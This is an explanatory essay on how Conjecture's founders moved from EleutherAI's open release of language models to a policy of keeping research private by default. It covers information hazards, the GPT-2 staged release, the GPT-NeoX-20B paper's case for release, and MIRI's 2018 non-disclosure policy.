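# Conjecture's move from building open AI models to keeping research secret

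## EleutherAI, Conjecture and the idea of an information hazard

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it around the beginning of 2022, and in March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had built some of the first large language models that anyone could download for free. (A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text.) EleutherAI's members worked in public, on a chat server open to strangers. At Conjecture, Leahy and Black adopted non-disclosure by default, the rule that work stays inside the organisation unless someone decides to publish it.

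They feared that a research result could bring dangerous AI closer just by becoming known. People usually call such a result an information hazard, or infohazard, though people in the field have used that word for at least three different things.

### EleutherAI

In 2020 OpenAI, an American AI company, unveiled GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Outsiders could send text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service, but OpenAI did not release the model itself. According to EleutherAI, Leahy, Black and Leo Gao opened a server on the chat platform Discord that July for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open.

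In 2019, as a student, Leahy had trained a copy of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and he still had generous access from that project to TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It was the height of the pandemic and the founders had spare time. A year later, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that they "didn't actually expect to get very far". The organisers first called the server "LibreAI" but soon renamed it after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty.

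The group's first major release, at the turn of 2021, was the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. It then released GPT-Neo in March 2021 (in versions of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters), GPT-J in June 2021 (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 (20 billion). GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world, though it was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. The members had code that could train a model of 175 billion parameters, but a global shortage of graphics chips delayed them.

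EleutherAI released all of these models with open weights, meaning that it published their trained parameters so that anyone could run, study or modify them. Someone who has the parameters can skip training, which is the expensive step. They can also use the model without anyone's permission and keep using it even if the publisher changes its mind.

Openness also helped the group get its hardware. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply the chips for a GPT-3-scale model. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to compress the model to make it cheaper to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side paid the other, and EleutherAI's members had intended to do the last two things anyway.

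They also had principled reasons for release, including safety research. Still, most contributors were hobbyists with jobs or degrees, and some used pseudonyms. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute with paid staff. It announced that Leahy and Black were stepping down as leaders to concentrate on Conjecture, though Leahy joined the new institute's board. The two men had held positions in both organisations for about a year, while EleutherAI was committed to working in public and Conjecture to keeping its work in-house by default.

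### Conjecture

Conjecture introduced itself publicly on 8 April 2022 as a startup that aimed "to scale alignment research" (Conjecture, 2022). Its founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers, but Alfour, the third founder, had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm that developed core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Leahy became Conjecture's chief executive.

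The founders wanted to train and study large models, develop new ways of thinking about what such models are, and work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. They promised to do this "without pushing the capabilities frontier". They planned to publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers post technical work, after reviewing each piece internally. From late 2022 the company moved towards its own research plan, cognitive emulation (CoEm), which aimed to build bounded AI systems that reason in human-like, checkable steps.

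Conjecture was a for-profit company, which is less usual for a group whose first aim is safety. The founders' argument was that a company with products could raise money quickly while keeping the most freedom to expand its research, and that the more investors it attracted, the easier it would be to pick those who supported the mission. They had not chosen a product when they launched. The investors whom they named were:

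- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software site GitHub
- Daniel Gross, an investor and startup founder
- Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, most of it from commercial investors.

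Conjecture's founders kept control of the company after taking investment. They held a supermajority of the voting shares and all the power on the board, which at first had a single seat. They said they hoped to keep both indefinitely, even if the company went public. Venture capital firms came to own around a third of the company, but they could not outvote the founders on what to publish or hold back. This also meant that nobody outside the company could hold the founders to a promise of secrecy.

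Writers disagree about when Conjecture began. Some say late 2021, when about four people were working on it. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) counts its eight months from March 2022, when the company had three founders and five early employees. Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years*, in mid-February 2024, that two years had passed since a group of seven gathered in a small coworking space in London, which would put the start a few weeks before March. They are most likely counting from different events: the first few colleagues starting work, the team coming together in one room, or the company operating with a full staff. The public announcement came after all of these.

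Conjecture gives March 2022 as its founding date, and this is the safest date to use. But if the founders were already building the company in late 2021, then while EleutherAI was preparing to release its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, Leahy and Black were setting up a company that would keep its models private.

### Capabilities, alignment and timelines

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to train, for example through a better chip layout for training runs or a change to a model's design that lets it learn more from the same text. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A single finding can advance both, so a company devoted to alignment might end up with capabilities results that it would rather not share.

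AGI timelines are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, will arrive. People with "short timelines" expect it within years rather than decades, and to "accelerate timelines" is to make it arrive sooner. Conjecture's founders assumed short timelines from the outset. They also generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, roughly the view that models of the current kind will keep becoming more capable as developers train larger ones on more data with more computing power. Together, these beliefs make the cost of training look like a safety matter, because anything that makes large training runs cheaper makes more capable models arrive sooner.

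### What counts as an information hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside false information, though it can also do damage. His definition is very broad, covering military secrets, embarrassing facts, knowledge that makes its owner a target, and even the spoiled ending of a story.

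He also sorted hazards by the form in which the information travels, and three of these forms matter for AI research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a capable team to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because pointing out one especially potent fact among thousands saves an adversary the search.

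Bostrom catalogued these harms without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open knowledge. He said that anyone drawing policy conclusions would have to address those questions first.

On the web forum LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, some people came to use the word for information that harms the person who hears it, and others for information that endangers everyone if it spreads. The forum's *Information Hazards* page, which collects posts on the subject, includes a February 2020 post meant to clear up the terminology and a September 2020 post in which the researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for an AI infohazard policy.

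Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk and the forum's founder, objected in July 2022 to using one word both for information that harms the person who learns it and for information that harms society. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, wanted to keep "infohazard" for the first, stranger case, where the hearer would say "Don't tell me that". The classic example is the ending of a novel that you are halfway through, which you might pay a penny not to hear. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox, by contrast, would do you no harm, and he did not expect it to harm his own thinking, but he would much rather that nobody knew it. The average person might even profit from knowing a recipe for nuclear weapons made from household materials, for instance by selling it, while society as a whole would be far worse off.

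The word had picked up a mystical air from the first kind of case, and he did not want people to associate that with ordinary dangerous knowledge. After considering "sociohazard" and a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard", he settled on "exfohazard" for the second kind.

One reader replied that people in biodefence still used Bostrom's broad sense and that it was only fair to let them keep the word. Some later LessWrong posts have "exfohazardous" or "exfohazards" in their titles, but the new term did not displace the old one. Conjecture, which published its secrecy policy two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, kept using "infohazard".

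Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) calls the term "infohazard" "underspecified" and sets out both meanings. It then narrows the second to cover only information whose spread would speed up the development of general AI. The policy therefore excludes embarrassing news about the company, and would exclude the smallpox genome, even though it is dangerous.

The examples Conjecture gave its staff include code that trains networks faster, a new technique that does so, and a new theory that leads to such a technique. Conjecture also counted it as a presumptive hazard to let outsiders know that it was using, or was interested in using, a technique already published by others to train networks faster, because this would draw attention to the idea. This applies Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard to machine learning.

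Suppose a researcher finds a trick that halves the cost of training a language model. Learning the trick doesn't harm the person who learns it. But a company that knows it can train the same model for half the money, or spend the old budget on a training run twice the size. If the trick gets out, every developer can do this and will reach the next level of capability sooner. In Yudkowsky's terms, the trick is an exfohazard rather than an infohazard. It is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense if the faster progress may lead to harm, and for Conjecture it is close to the standard case.

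The argument depends mostly on that "if". Someone who thinks that AI will turn out well, or that its speed makes no difference to safety, would see the same trick as useful engineering and want to publish it. Smallpox does not divide people in this way, since hardly anyone doubts that its release would be a catastrophe.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2023

- June to November 2019: Leahy, then a student, announces a copy of GPT-2. He publishes the full-size model in November, a week after OpenAI publishes the original.
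- July 2020: Leahy, Black and Gao start the Discord server that becomes EleutherAI.
- 1 January 2021: EleutherAI's paper on the Pile goes online.
- 21 March 2021: EleutherAI releases the weights of GPT-Neo.
- June 2021: EleutherAI releases GPT-J.
- February 2022: EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B.
- March 2022: Conjecture forms, by its own account, with three founders and five employees.
- 8 April 2022: Conjecture announces itself and its rule of non-disclosure by default.
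- 15 July 2022: Yudkowsky objects to the double use of "infohazard".
- 29 July 2022: Conjecture publishes its internal infohazard policy.
- 23 November 2022: Conjecture publishes a review of its first eight months.
- Early 2023: EleutherAI becomes a non-profit institute, and Leahy and Black give up its leadership.

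## EleutherAI's case for releasing language models

Leahy first had to decide whether to release a language model in June 2019, a year before EleutherAI existed, and he decided against it. An argument about norms among researchers persuaded him. EleutherAI's members did not answer that argument when they published their case for release two years later.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and only the smallest version of the model. It withheld the larger versions, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use them to automate spam, fake accounts and false news. OpenAI later called this a staged release. It described the decision as an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. Many journalists and social media users thought it was a publicity stunt.

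Leahy was then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. He later spoke to Toby Shevlane, who was writing a doctoral thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence*, on how AI researchers share their work. Leahy said he had seen OpenAI as a big entity hoarding information, and that its secrecy had made copying the model more attractive. He had never worked with this kind of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the project took about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google lent him the chips for free through a programme for researchers, and the main training run took about a week. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000.

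He posted this technical account on 6 June with an essay of about 11,000 words in favour of release. He said he would publish the full model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, and he asked readers to try. One of his arguments was that the technology might push people to get better at handling misinformation. He thought automatic detectors would only move people's trust from their own judgement to a machine's.

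Leahy had already released two smaller models, his training code and instructions for building the dataset. One of the models was slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released by then, making it the largest GPT-2 model that anyone could download. His offer to wait therefore covered only the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and anyone with enough hardware could already use his code to train their own.

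OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. He spent about an hour talking to Jack Clark, its head of policy, and two of the GPT-2 researchers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark told him more about possible misuse, including Russian disinformation campaigns, but Leahy was still inclined to release.

Buck Shlegeris changed Connor Leahy's mind about releasing GPT-2. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which does theoretical research on building superintelligent AI safely. He conceded that releasing the model would probably do little direct harm. But he worried that someone would eventually build a dangerous system, and that by then researchers would need to be used to giving each other time when one of them had safety concerns. OpenAI had just tried to take such time by withholding GPT-2, and was being mocked for it. Shlegeris argued that if Leahy, a student,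 overrode the company's decision, other developers would learn that caution was pointless.

Leahy announced on 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that he would not release the model. He stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself, but he now thought that delaying a release for further checks should be normal, and that researchers should respect such a delay even if the worry behind it proved wrong.

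The same day, he admitted in *Addendum*, a short companion post, that the model was much weaker than he had claimed. He explained that he had let training data leak into his tests, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and taken his published samples from a version about halfway through training. OpenAI helped him measure the model properly. The scores below show how badly each model predicts text, so lower is better.

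| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest one, which had 117 million parameters. It might still have saved someone computing time as a starting point for a better model. He wrote in a comment that, if anything, the failure had tempted him to publish, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. He withheld the model mainly to signal that he would cooperate. Critics of Conjecture later brought up the inflated claim, but the error also makes his decision easier to interpret, because by then he was following the norm for its own sake.

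Others released large models without waiting for OpenAI. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that performed almost as well as the original. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to replicate. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in early November, noting that larger models had come out since August but that it wanted to complete its staged release as a test case. Leahy put his own version online about a week later, when there was no longer any request to delay.

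### The 2021 argument from safety research

By June 2021 Leahy was helping to run EleutherAI, which planned to build a copy of GPT-3 more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Outsiders had repeatedly raised safety concerns about the plan. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI replied that its members took AI safety extremely seriously and were by now "quite certain" that release would do more good than harm.

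EleutherAI's main reason was that important safety research needs large models. They took seriously the possibility that the first AI powerful enough to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, with no radically new science. In that case, what researchers learn about present models may carry over to the dangerous ones. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only at scale. For example, including a few worked examples in a request noticeably improves the performance of large models but hardly helps small ones. Access through an online service is also inadequate, since interpretability researchers need the parameters themselves.

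The members were also confident that models of this size could not end the world, because GPT-3 had existed for a year without a catastrophe. They argued that this left a period in which outsiders could study such models before the technology became truly dangerous.

The claim about access has good evidence behind it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, describes other researchers' finding that its predecessor, GPT-J, was much better at sums that appeared often in its training data. This suggests that GPT-J was partly recalling answers. The researchers could discover this because EleutherAI had published both the model and the data. Black and colleagues expected the same of GPT-3 but could not check, since OpenAI had kept its training data private. Another team, which had tested only GPT-3, reported that worked examples did not help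 on a large set of exam questions. The examples did help GPT-NeoX-20B and a family of open models called FairSeq, so the finding was peculiar to GPT-3.

These results concern the behaviour of language models, and applying them to the alignment of far more capable systems depends on the transformer premise. If advanced AI works very differently, the research will be less useful, but someone who expects this also has less reason to fear the release.

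The inference from GPT-3's first year is weaker, because OpenAI could cut off anyone who abused its online service, while EleutherAI could not recall a downloaded model. A quiet year on OpenAI's service does show that a model of this size isn't catastrophic merely by existing, which is most of what EleutherAI's members claimed. It provides much less evidence about ordinary misuse once anyone can modify the model in private.

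Releasing a model gives everyone the same parameters, including people who want to make models more powerful. The argument for release therefore works only if releasing models helps safety researchers more than capabilities researchers. EleutherAI's members did not defend this claim in 2021, but they did in 2022.

### The claim that the damage was already done

EleutherAI's members wrote that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper about it. The paper showed that a developer could get a much better model simply by training a bigger one, and "the only secret was that it was possible". On this view, GPT-3 was what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and a downloadable copy would add little damage because the idea was already public.

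EleutherAI's members cited OpenAI's own estimate that it had a lead of about six months at best over anyone trying to replicate its work. They also listed six other large models that companies and institutes had already announced, including China's PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0 and South Korea's HyperCLOVA. They reasoned that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could.

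EleutherAI also claimed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. It argued that governments and large companies can train their own models, so withholding a copy would not stop them and would only deprive everyone else of the means to study the technology and defend against it.

Neither figure comes from a calculation. The claim about dangerous actors also assumes that the worst actors are the ones with money. A small group of fraudsters cannot train a model the size of GPT-3 but can download one. If such groups cause a substantial part of the harm, release matters much more than the members acknowledged.

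EleutherAI's own record also counts against the idea that anyone could train a model like GPT-3, since the chip shortage had kept its models far smaller. Withholding a trained model keeps that sort of barrier in place. But suppliers of computing power had a commercial interest in lowering it. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google gave away computing power for replicating GPT-2 partly because the resulting papers publicized its chips.

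The value of a six-month delay depends on how people use the time. Shevlane judged the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success because malicious users could not download a similar model for roughly four to seven months, and because several research groups followed OpenAI's lead. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will value half a year much more than someone who expects it in fifty.

In the long run, the members were plainly right that withholding a particular model cannot work. Simon Willison quotes a January 2026 estimate by Andrej Karpathy, one of Conjecture's investors, that the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73. But Karpathy credited many of the recent savings to an open code project in which people share faster training methods. The price falls partly because researchers publish what they find, so a policy of secrecy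 could slow the decline.

The argument also supports openness in general less than it first appears to. If the harm came from a paper that showed what was possible, the next such paper will do harm too, and researchers should think hard before publishing it. The members' reasoning justified copying GPT-3 after it had been announced, but not announcing a breakthrough of their own.

### Security through obscurity

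The members' last argument was a reply to OpenAI's original justification for holding back GPT-2, the danger of fake text. They borrowed the principle from computer security that a system is not secure if its safety depends on attackers not knowing how it works. Societies were already vulnerable to organised deception, they wrote, and restricting one tool would not change that. They argued that researchers had to study the attacks and develop countermeasures, and needed the models to do so.

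EleutherAI's members called language models a kind of "Photoshop for text". They argued that people had learned to live with doctored images without banning image editing or restricting research on it, and that troll farms were cheap and social media recommendation algorithms spread disinformation very effectively. They suspected that companies were engaging in security theatre when they put a model behind a paid service and presented this as a contribution to safety, since it cost the companies little or nothing.

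The principle works well for software because engineers can repair a flaw once they know about it, and the repair then protects everyone. A society may not be able to repair its habits of trust as quickly. If defences take years to build, a delay is useful even though the secret eventually gets out. Gaining that time was roughly the purpose of OpenAI's staged release. The comparison with Photoshop has a similar weakness, because a person has to make each doctored image, while a language model can produce text in bulk at almost no cost.

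EleutherAI members' doubts about the threat held up for GPT-2. In November 2019, OpenAI reported that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared on public platforms.

However, the argument covers only deception and similar misuse. Someone who worries mainly that open models bring AGI closer could accept it and still oppose the release. None of the three arguments answers the point Shlegeris made to Leahy in 2019, either. Shlegeris had already granted that the model would do little harm, and had asked what other developers would learn if people ignored a request for caution.

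### What the group would not release

The members did set a limit in the 2021 post. They would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might be able to do.

They drew no line between GPT-3 and a quadrillion parameters. In practice, they relied on staying behind the leading companies, since the case for release assumed that others already had something better. EleutherAI members repeated the point in discussions with safety researchers in 2022, when they described their models as far behind the frontier. But they don't seem to have turned it into a formal rule, with a threshold or a person responsible for applying it. A size limit would have been awkward to set anyway, because the members said it was very unclear when larger models would begin to show dangerous abilities.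 A model well short of a quadrillion parameters might already have them.

### The GPT-NeoX-20B paper

EleutherAI made its fullest case for releasing models in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, which appeared in April 2022. Black was a lead author, and Leahy helped write the part on alignment. They announced Conjecture the same month.

Black and colleagues called the public release the paper's most important contribution. They published the final parameters, the code, and snapshots of the model from every thousandth step of its 150,000-step training run, so that others could study how it learned. They repeated the argument from safety research, and this time directly addressed the risk of speeding up capabilities research. They accepted that the release might do so but expected the effect to be small.

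One reason for releasing the models was that the organisations pushing hardest on capabilities already had stronger ones. GPT-NeoX-20B was the thirteenth-largest model of its type, and in the paper's comparison on 17 language tasks, the largest GPT-3 scored higher on 15, though some gaps were within the margin of error. The other reason was the 2021 argument that the crucial discovery was that scaling works at all. Many groups had since built large models, so the particular code and parameters mattered less.

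The people who stood to gain were therefore those without the money to train a model. Black and colleagues thought that this favoured safety, because the large laboratories employed far fewer people on ethics and alignment than on capabilities. The previous year's argument had lacked this step. It is plausible, but it compares staff inside the laboratories, while the effect of the release depends on the mix of people outside them. Those people included ethics and alignment researchers, but also startups and academics who wanted more powerful models. The paper does not estimate the proportions.

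Black and colleagues also objected that companies calling large models too dangerous to release wanted to restrict other people's use but not their own. They argued that a government or corporation that can afford to train a model is much more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual. This is a fair objection to any developer that treats its own access as harmless, though someone might reply that individuals are numerous and that a company has a reputation to lose.

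They described several lines of alignment research that the model might support:

- Researchers could take the network apart to see how it reaches its answers, and perhaps catch deceptive processes before they cause trouble.
- A model trained on human writing seems to pick up a useful representation of human values, which might help to train other systems to pursue what people want.
- Developers could make a model split a problem into steps or write out its reasoning in words. The authors warned that the written reasoning might have little to do with how the model actually decides.
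- A language model can imitate an agent pursuing a goal, and researchers could test whether such imitations are less prone to seek power than agents trained directly to achieve goals.
- Language models could assist alignment researchers or automate part of their work, although the authors acknowledged that this might speed up capabilities research too.

The authors offered GPT-NeoX-20B as a public platform for experiments that might generalise, and did not claim that the model itself needed alignment. They wrote that the argument for releasing it "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances", and urged anyone releasing a powerful model or advancing the frontier to think carefully about what to publish, how and when. So Black and Leahy had publicly supported release in a particular case, for a model that others had already overtaken, and could consistently oppose it in a different one.

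### Research in public

EleutherAI shared its research process as well as its finished models. In *EleutherAI* (October 2022), Phang, Bradley and colleagues wrote that the group had conducted its research in public from the beginning, an approach they called "science in the open". Its Discord server had no formal membership, and anyone could read every conversation there except those in a few channels for administration and moderation.

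Projects started when a member wanted to study a question or build something. The member would usually try a few experiments alone and then recruit volunteers. Once the plan was clear, the member could ask for time on the group's shared computers. Busy projects got their own channel, where people outside the project could read along, suggest a fix or join in. Almost all of this happened in writing, so a newcomer could search the history to find out why the team made a decision. Phang and colleagues knew of people with little background in computer science who became core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks.

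EleutherAI's members thought working in the open improved their research. People shared half-formed guesses and negative results that they would never have put in a paper, and outsiders working on similar problems gave advice. Ideas also spread quickly. After a member shared an image-generation program called VQGAN-CLIP, others soon produced many improved variants.

The paper acknowledges that volunteers lost interest and left work unfinished. It also acknowledges that better-funded groups could take an idea from the server and publish it first without credit, a risk the authors thought worth accepting.

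The last difficulty they listed was that some information should not be public at all. EleutherAI could debate a model's release in advance, as it had with GPT-NeoX-20B, but it could not review every conversation on its open server, so it relied on members to use good judgement about what they shared. People there discussed new ideas in public before anyone had decided whether they were safe to spread. This was a serious gap for anyone who agreed with the group that the idea behind GPT-3 had done the damage long before anyone could download a copy of the model.

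## Conjecture's case for non-disclosure by default

The first reason Leahy gave when asked to justify Conjecture's policy was EleutherAI's trouble containing ideas on an open server. When the company announced itself in April 2022, a LessWrong reader pointed out that its policy differed from EleutherAI's practice and asked whether the founders had changed their minds and would keep publishing their models.

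Leahy replied that Conjecture and EleutherAI were separate organisations and that EleutherAI would continue to work in the open. He described the new default as a modest change, mainly a more deliberate way of choosing what to publish. Over the next few months, he and his colleagues gave further arguments for it in a question-and-answer session, an interview and the infohazard policy of July 2022.

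### Publication is irreversible

Leahy's central argument was that information cannot be taken back once it has spread. A company that keeps a result private can still publish it later. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), in the version on the company's website, told staff to assume that anything they had shared was "permanently, irreversibly, out there".

He wanted people to share information deliberately, after enough time to think, but he did not want to make publishing as difficult as possible. He told an interviewer that the policy was like wearing a seatbelt. Conjecture would probably release most of its work, and perhaps nearly all of its interpretability research, but it would keep each result private until it knew whether the result was safe.

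Conjecture's rule also requires the person who wants to publish to make the case for doing so. When everyone shares everything, a researcher who worries about an idea has to persuade colleagues to stop talking about it. Leahy wanted people at the company to be able to ask for secrecy without losing standing with colleagues, let alone a job or a promotion.

In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers could get a better model from the same computing budget by training a smaller network on more text. Leahy said he had heard that DeepMind's safety teams wanted to keep this secret and that its capabilities researchers pushed back. The story is hearsay, but the Chinchilla result is a good example of what worried him, because it was a short, general finding that any developer could use to train better models.

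### Capability gains from alignment work

Leahy thought serious work on prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with current methods, was "almost guaranteed" to produce ideas for making those systems more powerful.

This could happen by accident. A researcher might adjust a network to make it easier to interpret and find that it had become five times more efficient. It could also happen because alignment is useful in itself. Leahy suggested that lack of alignment was one of the main limits on the usefulness of current models. For example, a model trained only to continue text may respond to a question by writing more questions. Training it to answer makes it do more of what its user intends, which also makes it a better product.

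Leahy said that EleutherAI had already kept at least two capabilities advances quiet after its members discovered them before anyone else. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Models solve many problems better this way. EleutherAI later published the idea. Chain-of-thought prompting also interests alignment researchers, and Black and colleagues had included it in their list of projects for GPT-NeoX-20B.

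One example makes the claim quite plausible, though it doesn't establish a guarantee. It is harder to tell how much Conjecture would have to withhold if the claim is true. Accidental discoveries might be rare enough to withhold case by case. But Leahy also said that making a model more aligned almost always makes it stronger. If so, the alignment techniques that work best would also be the most likely to count as hazards, and the rule would keep them from other safety researchers. Leahy expected Conjecture to publish most of its interpretability work, which suggests that he did not mean to apply the rule so strictly.

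### What an open community cannot contain

Leahy thought EleutherAI had done an astoundingly good job of not promoting every interesting discovery, considering how it was set up. But because it was a public community, there was a limit to what it could hold back.

In the July policy, Conjecture illustrated the problem with some arithmetic. Suppose that each person has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets. The chance that 30 people all do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%. The chance drops sharply if people are slightly less reliable, and it is much better in a small group:

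| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | All of 5 people do | All of 30 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the figures for five follow from the same formula. The calculation treats each person's discretion as independent of everyone else's, which isn't quite right, because colleagues share habits and software and so may all be careful or all be careless. The conclusion that secrets should stay in small groups doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though, and Conjecture used that conclusion to justify restricting secrets even among its own staff. EleutherAI's members could keep an idea to themselves, as they had with chain-of-thought prompting, but anything they discussed in the server's public channels was open to everyone.

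### A company rather than more computing power

Conjecture wrote in the policy that alignment needed coordinated organisations whose management could use resources in a trustworthy way. It called this a major reason for founding a company instead of giving EleutherAI more computing power.

Leahy had found research with volunteers frustrating. They were talented, but they worked in their free time and wanted to do interesting things, so dull jobs such as fixing bugs and collecting data often didn't get done. The problem got worse once the pandemic eased and people had social lives again. He had thought about starting a company early in EleutherAI's existence but had put the idea aside. The idea became concrete in about September or October 2021, when Nat Friedman offered to help EleutherAI, met Leahy for coffee in Germany and asked whether he had ever considered starting a company.

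All this is a good argument for hiring staff, but not by itself for secrecy. Conjecture acknowledged in the same document that coordination depends on sharing information, because managers need to know what people are doing to direct the research, check that it is useful and avoid duplicating projects. The company also estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are valuable only because they help other people think. Secrecy therefore made coordination harder, which Conjecture accepted as a drawback.

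The argument for non-disclosure also does not explain why the founders needed their own company. During a question-and-answer session on the Alignment Forum the weekend after the launch, a reader asked why they hadn't joined an existing organisation. The reader noted that large models are expensive to develop and that separate organisations communicate poorly, especially if one keeps its work private. Conjecture replied that its founders had their own research agenda and could not expect another laboratory to give them a team to pursue it. The company hoped to set up good communication channels with the other safety groups, and said that every group it had spoken to was interested.

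Conjecture hoped that organisations with infohazard policies like its own could talk to each other more freely, but this required others to adopt such policies. In November 2022, Conjecture reported that many people had expressed support but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy. As far as it knew, one had adopted such a policy privately.

### Short timelines and racing developers

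Leahy said he knew of no other organisation that was fully committed to acting on the possibility of AGI within five years. He thought even a 30% chance of AGI that soon was enough to change what one should do. In the July policy, Conjecture wrote that AGI was not many years off, that developers were racing towards it and that aligned organisations were "not really listened to". Some leaks would do little damage and others a great deal, and it was usually unclear beforehand which were which, so Conjecture preferred to be cautious about all of them.

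Short timelines also make secrecy more practical. Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. Someone who expects AGI in five years needs to keep quiet for five years at most.

The race between developers supports Conjecture's case less clearly. It makes a leak more dangerous, because several well-funded companies are ready to use whatever they learn. But those companies also employ many researchers who are looking for the same things and may soon find them on their own. Leahy said that people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had all understood the idea behind GPT-3 and had worked it out very fast.

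Secrecy can also make a race worse if other companies misread it. A reader asked how Conjecture would prove to AGI developers that it was not competing with them, since its own website described it as an "artificial general intelligence company". Conjecture admitted the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. It said it knew of no reliable way to signal its intentions beyond stating them and visibly acting on them. But under non-disclosure by default, outsiders see less of what a company does, which makes it harder for them to tell a safety company from a competitor.

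### Models

Conjecture applied the same default to its trained models. Leahy said the company might release one after considering the particular case and consulting outside alignment researchers.

The company intended to train models close to the state of the art without going beyond it. In the April session, Conjecture explained that training its own models would let it control the conditions of its experiments. It could train the same design at several sizes to see how an alignment technique scales, and study how a model changes during training. Some properties might appear only in models close to the frontier, most of which were private. EleutherAI's members had given very similar reasons for publishing models, since outside researchers needed them for the same experiments. Conjecture's founders could now run such experiments in-house, but researchers elsewhere still depended on somebody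 releasing a model.

Conjecture also had a commercial reason to keep its models private. It planned to sell software that ran on its internal models, so customers could use a model without having its parameters. This reason would have applied even if the company had no safety concerns, so keeping the models private is weaker evidence of its motives than withholding research findings. Still, the owner of an online service can change the model, restrict it or switch it off, which it can't do with copies that people have downloaded.

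### MIRI's decision in 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shlegeris worked when he persuaded Leahy in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, had adopted non-disclosure by default in 2018, before Conjecture did. In its *2018 update* (2018), published that November, MIRI said that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. A few months later, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as covering its research overall.

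MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic questions, such as what it means for an AI system to reason about the real world. It could not predict whether the answers would help people build more powerful AI. MIRI compared one possible outcome to interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers so that the user knows how large the error might be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if alignment theory turned out the same way, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. The other comparison was to probability theory, which cannot classify a photograph of a cat but was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. In that case, the benefit of publishing alignment theory was much less clear. Nobody could tell in advance which outcome to expect, and finding out might take years, so MIRI favoured potentially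 very long delays before publishing.

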